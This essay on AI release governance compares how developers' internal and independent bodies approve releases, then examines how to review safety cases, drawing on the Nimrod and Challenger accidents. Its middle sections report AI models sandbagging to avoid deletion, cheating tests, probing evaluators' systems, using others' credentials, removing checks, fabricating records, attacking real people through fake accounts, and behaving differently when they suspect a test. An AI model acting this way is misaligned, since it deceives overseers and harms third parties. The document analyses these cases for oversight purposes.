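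In early December, Anthropic's policy was at version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. Its main product is the Risk Report, which internal experts draft and colleagues check for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it. Anthropic sends the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only after the two have decided.

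The board and the trust therefore ordinarily learn of a decision after two executives have made it, and they may learn quite late. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model, although Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between reports, it reviews in the next report whether that decision was reasonable.

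The RSO holds several roles that might be better kept apart. The RSO approves development and release decisions, proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder may be freer than a junior employee to refuse the chief executive, but also has a great deal of money and reputation invested in the company. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive.

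Anthropic has tried to limit the conflict. Staff can report a suspected violation to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and if the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on such reports. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, so many people have enough information to notice a bad argument. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. These measures make it harder to hide a poor decision, but they don't give anyone the power to block it.

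One clause in Anthropic's policy takes the final say away from the two executives who normally have it. If marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the danger, plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, and either could refuse. But Anthropic names no one in particular to decide whether the clause applies, and the RSO has the general job of interpreting the policy. The two executives would therefore probably judge whether they had lost their final say. They could also avoid the clause by writing a case that relies on the model's benefits and mentions competitors only in passing. Letting the trust decide whether the clause applies would mostly fix this.

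#### What the trust can do

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is over who sits on the company's board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a special class of shares, Class T, that Anthropic added to this structure to let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. By design, the trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists their fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

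According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. Authorised seats can be vacant, so the trust's directors may not be a majority of those sitting. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, counted seven seats on 7 October, before the filing. The trust elected four, but one of those was vacant. The other three belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and a director whom investors elected. If the six sitting directors had split according to who elected them, the vote would have been tied three to three, and the chief executive breaks ties. He could therefore have cast the deciding vote on a motion to overrule him about a release. Filling the vacant seat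 would prevent such a tie.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it has to act through the directors it elects. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan has long experience of a business that must satisfy an outside regulator before it can sell its products. But neither man is an AI researcher, and they will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical evidence.

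It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, which has no vote. After the share sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The post by loops found nothing in Anthropic's pre-sale certificate of incorporation that would let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such rule must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an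 AI safety body.

Anthropic strengthened the trust in April 2026 by formalising its regular briefings and giving it the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The trustees can also address the public to some extent, since Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with their commentary. SAG has no equivalent, though a commentary in the company's own annual report is much weaker than a right to publish an objection on the day of a release.

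### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other three large developers leave the decision with management and put less of the procedure in writing.

Google DeepMind uses councils to decide on releases. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. An earlier version named bodies that could fill this role, including DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council. Executives, including the chief operating officer and a co-founder, have led both. Such a council has a right of approval, which SAG lacks. But its members work for Google, and the public can't see which council made a given decision or how the vote went.

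DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, partly so that no single company would control the most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without such a structure, and that a body staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Staff send them test results from before and after safeguards, with a recommendation arguing that the remaining risk is no higher than medium and that the benefits outweigh it. The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This is useful because it makes the person who signs responsible for the quality of the evidence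 as well as for the conclusion. The only checks above the officers are Microsoft's ordinary ones, internal audit and the board.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team read an assessment of the residual risk and could approve the release, ask for more information or require more safeguards. Meta did not say who was on the team.

Shareholders could in principle replace a company's leaders, but at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, founders hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic's founders will be in a similar position on matters outside the trust's control. Microsoft is the only one of the five with an ordinary spread of shareholders and no nonprofit or trust above it, but that doesn't make its shareholders likely to vote for a slower release.

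### How the bodies compare

The table applies the five tests to each body. Where it gives "management", the company has not published finer detail.

| Body | Who appoints | Who can remove | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | Can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Same, by not renewing one-year terms | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No, it advises | No stated right |
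| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | Same board | Briefings and any report it demands | Yes, it can delay or halt | No stated right; proceedings are confidential |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Management | Management | Full Risk Report and internal feedback | Yes, with the chief executive | Approves the report Anthropic publishes |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Terms last one year; the full rules are not public | Full Risk Report, after the decision; regular briefings | Only when marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise through directors | Commentary in an annual report |
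| Google DeepMind: safety councils | Management | Management | Safety case | Yes | No stated right |
| Microsoft: executive officers | Management | Management | Test results and staff recommendation | Yes | No stated right |
| Meta: leadership team (2025) | Management | Management | Residual risk assessment | Yes | No stated right |

A "yes" in the fifth column means less for some bodies than for others. The officers at Microsoft and Meta can stop a release because they are the management, so their power is not a check on management. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust are the only two bodies that management does not appoint. The committee has more power to stop a release, but the trust has a stronger guarantee of information, since Anthropic must send it the full report and the internal criticism of it. A body with both the committee's power and the trust's access would be a clear improvement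 on either. None of the seven bodies has a stated right to publish an objection when it disagrees with a release.

### Two failures of approval

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board with a power that SAG lacks. OpenAI said the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4.

Microsoft nevertheless tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the joint board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. He said the board learned of it through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesman at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged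 that Bing had run small tests mixing in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them later.

OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India by chance. An employee asked one of them about it as a long board meeting ended, according to Keach Hagey's March 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal and the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it during the meeting.

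The second failure came around the same time. Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved several features of GPT-4, some of them controversial. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the documents. In Hagey's account, the joint board had approved only one of the three features. The New Yorker also reported that Toner found the most controversial features had not been approved.

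Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired OpenAI's board, replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that product safety concerns had not led the board to fire Altman in November 2023. That conclusion does not settle whether Altman had misinformed the directors about the approvals. Toner helped to fire Altman and has an interest in showing that she was right, so her memory alone would be weak evidence. Documents showing what the joint board had approved would be much better evidence, but they are not public.

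Each failure would probably have been easy to prevent. The joint board had a right of approval, but Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could start a test without the board's approval. That right is only as strong as the control over the release, so the engineers who switch a model on should have to see the signed approval first. The directors relied on the chief executive's spoken summary until one of them asked for the paperwork. Anthropic's rule that the board and trust receive the underlying report and the internal feedback would have helped, and OpenAI's committee could get the same protection by routinely demanding every SAG recommendation.

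When OpenAI's board fired Altman, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Toner and most of the other directors who had removed him left the board. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive will hesitate to do so over a single release, and may fail if it tries. Anthropic's trust has the same problem whenever its approval is not required, because it can then act only through elections to the board. OpenAI's committee now has a better tool because it can order a halt to one model without dismissing anyone.

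### Should executives have the final word?

There is a good case for leaving the decision with executives. If one named person accepts the risk, everyone knows whom to blame, whereas members of a committee can each feel that the responsibility isn't theirs, which is why the US military requires a named official to sign. Executives can also question the people who built the model, and they know about unreleased models and security problems that an outside trustee would need weeks to understand.

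The third argument is that executives do sometimes stop, and can do so faster than a board that meets a few times a year. Axios reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's leaders paused two weeks of training for deployment and kept the company's largest planned training run on hold after they concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. In November OpenAI said it had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety standards.

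Some of the people who write these policies also think that fixed rules become outdated. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's move away from hard commitments such as its old pledge to pause. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that flexibility is the new policy's fundamental design principle, and he expected the policy to have only some influence on what Anthropic does. Both can be right, but the more a policy relies on judgment, the more its value depends on who is making the judgments.

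The case against giving executives the final word starts with their incentives. Reuters, in the article carried by The Standard, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. The people who make the final decisions there and at OpenAI are responsible for growth as well as safety, and a delay hurts the business immediately, while the harm it prevents may never be visible. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. No court has tested these allegations, but the executives' conflict of interest exists even if all of them fail.

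Accountability is also weaker than it sounds. A military official who accepts a risk answers to a superior who did not build the weapon and does not profit from it. An AI company's chief executive answers to a board that may know only what the chief executive has told it, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2022. If a model caused a catastrophe, no later penalty would be proportionate to the damage.

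Knowledge and speed justify less executive control than they seem to. Executives' knowledge is a reason for them to make the first judgment and explain it, so that a second body can use the explanation. Speed matters mostly for stopping a model, since an emergency may require withdrawing one within an hour but very rarely requires releasing one that quickly. The rules can therefore let any one of several people halt a model, but require at least two independent parties to approve the release of one that has crossed a serious threshold.

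Requiring an independent body's approval would take time, and that body can be wrong too. It might block a model that would have helped defenders find security flaws, or approve whatever it is shown because it lacks the staff to check. Requiring its approval only for the few models above the highest thresholds would keep delays rare. The US military similarly requires sign-off from higher-ranking officials for higher levels of risk. Anthropic already applies this principle when it needs the trust's consent for a marginal-risk argument, and OpenAI could do so by requiring the Safety and Security Committee's approval for each Critical model. At present, a release can go ahead unless the committee steps in.

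## Checking the developer's safety case

The executive or independent committee that makes the final decision relies on a file written by the developer's own staff. Companies arrange this file differently, but a complete one combines the contents of OpenAI's two reports. It covers what the model could do in tests, how severe harm could come about, how well the safeguards work, what risk remains, and where the evidence is weak.

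Engineers use a safety case to explain how the results in the file lead to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Without that explanation, a reviewer could confirm every item and still not know whether the model is safe enough.

### How a safety case fits together

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides the people responsible for British military aircraft, draws on the work of the safety engineer Tim Kelly. Kelly found that people often neglect the argument. They collect test reports and leave readers to work out why the reports show that the aircraft is safe. He also considered an argument unfounded if no evidence supports it.

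The main claim has to specify a use and a setting, since nobody can show that a system is safe for every purpose. Engineers then break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. In the invented example of a model that could help build a weapon, the main claim might be that a public release with filters on will cause no more than one catastrophe in 5,000 years, which depends on three other claims.

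| Claim | Possible evidence | What the argument has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers make no more than 50 serious attempts a year | Records of banned accounts, police estimates | Why attackers whom nobody noticed don't raise the number |
| Safeguards let through no more than 0.04 percent of attempts | Attacks by hired testers | Why the testers are as skilled as real attackers |
| No more than 1 percent of the attempts that get through cause a catastrophe | Laboratory trials, expert judgment | Why people in the trials resemble real attackers |

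Together the three figures meet the limit exactly. The last column deserves the most attention, because a developer can fill the middle one with accurate results and leave the last one blank. Feakins and colleagues found this fault in a published framework for AI hacking risks. Its designers based the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on test results. Without an argument linking the two, a reader can't tell whether the model failed the tests because it lacked the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools.

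The evidence for a complex system can be vast, so reviewers normally read a safety case report, which summarises the argument and points to the evidence. A reviewer who reads only the report is trusting its writers to have linked every claim correctly to the evidence. Tracing two or three important claims back to the original test logs takes fairly little effort.

### Does the threat list leave anything out?

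A threat left out of a safety case is the hardest error to spot, because nothing in the document points to it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

A developer's criteria for listing threats can also leave some out. OpenAI sets capability thresholds and required safeguards for a type of harm only if it meets five conditions. The harm must be plausible, severe, measurable through tests, impossible to cause in the same way with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions keep the list manageable, but they exclude any harm that nobody knows how to measure, however likely it is. OpenAI keeps a separate list of dangers that it studies without setting thresholds, such as help with nuclear weapons and models that undermine their own safeguards. Reviewers should read that list as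 closely as the main one.

Another way to find gaps is to check whether the threat list would have covered recent incidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve harmful code. In another case, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. A threat list that covers only malicious users would miss both incidents.

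### Did the tests draw out the model's full abilities?

In December 2026 AISI published the results of a test in which a model had to take over a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI had spent five months building it. An OpenAI model solved it the first time AISI ran the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

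AISI, like OpenAI, treats such results as a lower bound on a model's ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists a larger budget and human steering among the factors that could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168, and a serious attacker could spend a hundred times as much. A test that a model passes every time also can't show how much more the model can do.

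The file should state how much computing power each attempt used, which tools the model had, how many tries it got, whether experts guided it, and whether the testers had removed its trained refusals. If a model failed a dangerous task under tight limits, the reviewer has learned little about what it could do without them.

Some models may also hide their abilities during tests, which is known as sandbagging. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, one model worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. OpenAI's framework sensibly requires the company to either find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

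Scores can also be too high if models cheat. AISI has caught models cheating in capability tests, and it treats its counts of these cases as lower bounds because its monitor probably misses some. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. A reviewer should ask whether anyone read the records of the successful runs or only counted the successes.

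### Do the tests resemble real use?

AISI's simulated network was in some ways easier to attack than a real one. No security staff were watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network also lacked cloud services, which most organisations rely on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test is good evidence that the ability exists, but poor evidence of how often a real attack would succeed.

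Developers can test everyday behaviour by starting from real work. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them, while another model imitates the software tools' responses. This covers a wider range of tasks than researchers could invent. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in the imitated responses can reveal that the setting is artificial.

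The tested product may also differ from the one on sale. Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate, for example, measures the model without its additional filters. For each result, the reviewer needs to know which version of the model the testers used, and with which filters and tools.

### Do the safeguards cover every route of access?

Filters on a public app don't stop people who reach the model another way. These include users of the developer's programming interface, customers of cloud companies that resell the model, customers with permission to retrain it, trusted partners with some filters lifted, the company's own staff and contractors, and thieves who copy the model. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for 133 million chats by contractors.

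A developer's written rules may differ between routes to harm. For example, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before a model at the High level in biology is released to outsiders. Until then, it requires only security controls, so a reviewer should ask what would stop a malicious employee from misusing the model.

A single unprotected route can account for almost all the risk. Suppose the safeguards in the invented example meet the required bypass rate of 0.04 percent, but one of the 50 yearly attempts comes through a route with no safeguards. The other 49 attempts produce about 0.02 bypasses a year, and the unprotected attempt adds one more. The risk is then about 0.0102 catastrophes a year, 51 times the limit, and better filters on the main route would hardly change it.

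### What would have to be true for the conclusion to fail?

The checks so far follow the developer's argument. A reviewer should also assume that the conclusion is wrong and work out how that could have happened.

In the invented example, the risk equals the limit, so a 51st attempt in a year would exceed it. A newly published trick that raises the bypass rate to 50 percent would increase the risk far more, to 50 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.25 catastrophes a year while it works. If the developer takes a week to block it, that week adds about 0.005 expected catastrophes, 24 times the limit for the whole year. To keep the risk from such tricks alone within the limit, they could work for no more than about seven hours a year in total before the developer blocked them.

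A safety case that relies on filters also needs evidence of how fast the developer notices and fixes a bypass. A developer could omit this evidence without saying anything false. A reviewer would probably find the gap by asking for a written list of the conditions that would reverse the conclusion, as the European code requires, and then asking how the company would learn that one of them had occurred.

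### What clean test results can prove

If testers attack the safeguards 1,000 times and never get through, that is strong evidence for many purposes, but its strength has a simple mathematical limit.

If safeguards let through a share p of attempts, the chance that they stop all n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, at least one attempt would succeed in more than 95 percent of such test series.

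For 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3 percent. In the invented example, a rate that high would mean 50 × 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.0015 catastrophes a year, 7.5 times the limit. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but 1,000 clean trials aren't enough to establish that. To support a rate of 0.04 percent, the developer needs 3 ÷ 0.0004 = 7,500 clean trials, or nearly 12,000 trials in total if testers get through once.

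These figures assume that each trial is independent and as skilled as a real attack. A thousand rewordings of one trick are closer to one trial than to a thousand. If only 100 of the 1,000 trials match the skill of real attackers, the bound for real attackers is 3 percent. Automated attacks can easily supply large numbers of trials, but the developer then has to argue that they are as inventive as attacks by people. The count should start again whenever the developer changes the safeguards, since earlier trials tested a different system. A developer that reports 1,000 trials without a bypass should therefore also report how many bypasses it fixed before the count began.

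Several layers of protection can reduce the number of trials needed, if the developer can show that the layers fail independently. Suppose that the model's refusals and a separate filter each let through 2 percent of attempts. If the failures are unrelated, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of attempts get past both, which is the required 0.04 percent. About 150 clean trials of each layer would support each 2 percent figure. But someone skilled enough to trick the model will probably also be better than most people at getting past the filter. If half of the attempts that beat the first layer also beat the second, the combined rate is 1 percent, 25 times too high. A few hundred trials can't settle whether the failures are related, so the developer has to explain why the same trick wouldn't work on both.

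Developers can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave, and the agents adjust their approach after each response. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to such a search, because the attempts aren't a random sample of real use. A search that finds nothing may be better evidence than thousands of ordinary trials, but only if the searchers are good at finding failures. One way to test them is to plant known flaws in a test model and count how many they catch.

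### When the model suspects a test

A clean trial is also weaker evidence of safety if the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. This problem is growing. In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's paper on its pre-release tests, that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

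If a model behaves well in all 1,000 of a developer's trials but raises the question of whether it is being tested in 96 percent of them, the most pessimistic view is that only the other 40 trials count. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/40, or 7.5 percent, instead of 0.3 percent. This is too harsh, because a model that raises the question may behave the same way in real use, but a reviewer can't assume it does.

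Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings. The models did so 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real use. They mentioned a test in at least 57 percent of the test cases and at most 23.5 percent of the real ones. Much seemed to depend on what they thought the researchers were testing. They succeeded 61 percent of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

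In contrast, Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Since the effect can go in either direction, reviewers have no standard correction to apply and need the developer to measure the effect on the model under review.

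cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic hasn't done this well enough for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure, but without the effect a reviewer doesn't know how far to discount the results.

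A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such measurements. According to IAPS, when AISI tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers therefore need access to a model's internals, partly so they can alter its internal states during a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

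In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. After the July incident, they recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

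Clean results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. It had just refuelled from another aircraft, and fuel had probably overflowed, run back along the outside of the fuselage, leaked inside and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. The crew couldn't reach the compartment where the fire started, and it had no equipment to detect or put out a fire.

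The manufacturer of RAF Nimrod XV230 and the Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before it was lost. The danger came from changes to the aircraft in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so those preparing the safety case had years of records to work from. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss (summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

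The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open.

The ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge. It accepted BAE's work without reading the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". The independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

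The safety case also contained plain factual errors, which the Military Aviation Authority sets out in its manual:

- It credited the compartment with a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist.
- It treated the hot pipe as being in use only when the engines started, although crews used it throughout the flight.
- It relied on insulation around the pipe that had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
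- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although couplings across the fleet had leaked about 30 times a year in 1988.

By the 3/n rule, supporting that last figure would have taken three million flying hours without a leak. People who flew or serviced Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors. But nobody at the aircraft's home base, RAF Kinloss, helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

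Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into paperwork. That record was also less reassuring than people assumed, because a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, missed the biggest problem, which it could have found without knowing anything about aircraft fires by opening the reports and counting the unfinished hazards. A reviewer of an AI model can make the same check by counting how many of the listed threats have a finished assessment, a named safeguard and a measurement of how well that safeguard works.

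### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod case had faults common to many military safety cases. Their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe and didn't look for reasons why it might not be, so the conclusion was never in doubt. The diagrams engineers use to lay out claims and evidence can encourage this, because they start with the goal of showing that the system is safe and the engineer then adds support underneath. Kelly warned that large, colourful diagrams can make their makers and readers overconfident.

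Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar complaint about safety cases for AI. He argued that they make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does consist of collecting evidence about risks, starting early in development, so the complaint applies to cases written badly or too late. Haddon-Cave didn't want to abolish safety cases either, and called them "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and have the armed forces write them instead of the manufacturer, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

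The reply is right about the method. Without a written argument, a reviewer has only test results, and the developer's bias remains but is harder to see. But neither reply deals with the incentives of an AI developer. Haddon-Cave's advice to write the case in-house made sense for the armed forces, because their own people would die if it was wrong. An AI company also writes its safety case in-house, but it is selling the system that the case covers.

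A better remedy for AI is to have a separate team use the same evidence to write the strongest case against release. Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read such a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence, among others, considered the idea and rejected it. Their objection is a reason to keep safety cases, but only a weak reason not to use both. Kelly noted that writing a safety case and criticising one take different skills, and that organisations often overlook the second. A company with nobody who can write a good case against release probably can't check its safety case properly either.

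## Why developers' risk estimates tend to run low

Developers who assess their own products work under pressures that mostly push their risk estimates down, so they understate risks more often than they overstate them. These pressures affect honest people too. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is the best case to study, because investigators published the engineers' memos and questioned the managers who overruled them.

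### The warnings about Challenger's seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, and the second was meant to seal the joint if the first failed.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced the warnings back to 1977. In a pressure test that year, the joint opened slightly, although its designers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, objected to the design in memos in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to either memo.

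Gas first burned an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage, but NASA and Thiokol responded by calculating how much damage a ring could survive. In 1984 they put the greatest possible loss at 0.090 inches of rubber and noted that a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the second ring held back the gas. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row.

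In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had solved it. When the Rogers Commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA staff entered the problem as closed by mistake five days before Challenger's launch, so the launch constraint never came up in the final reviews.

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his management that a similar failure in a joint between booster segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the lack of progress with "HELP!"

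They also suspected that cold made the problem worse. One of the worst leaks had come on the coldest launch up to then, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol tested how well a squeezed ring stayed in contact with the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F it never lost contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

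### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch time. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah spoke by telephone with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F because the company had no flight experience at lower temperatures.

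George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided among themselves that Thiokol would recommend launch.

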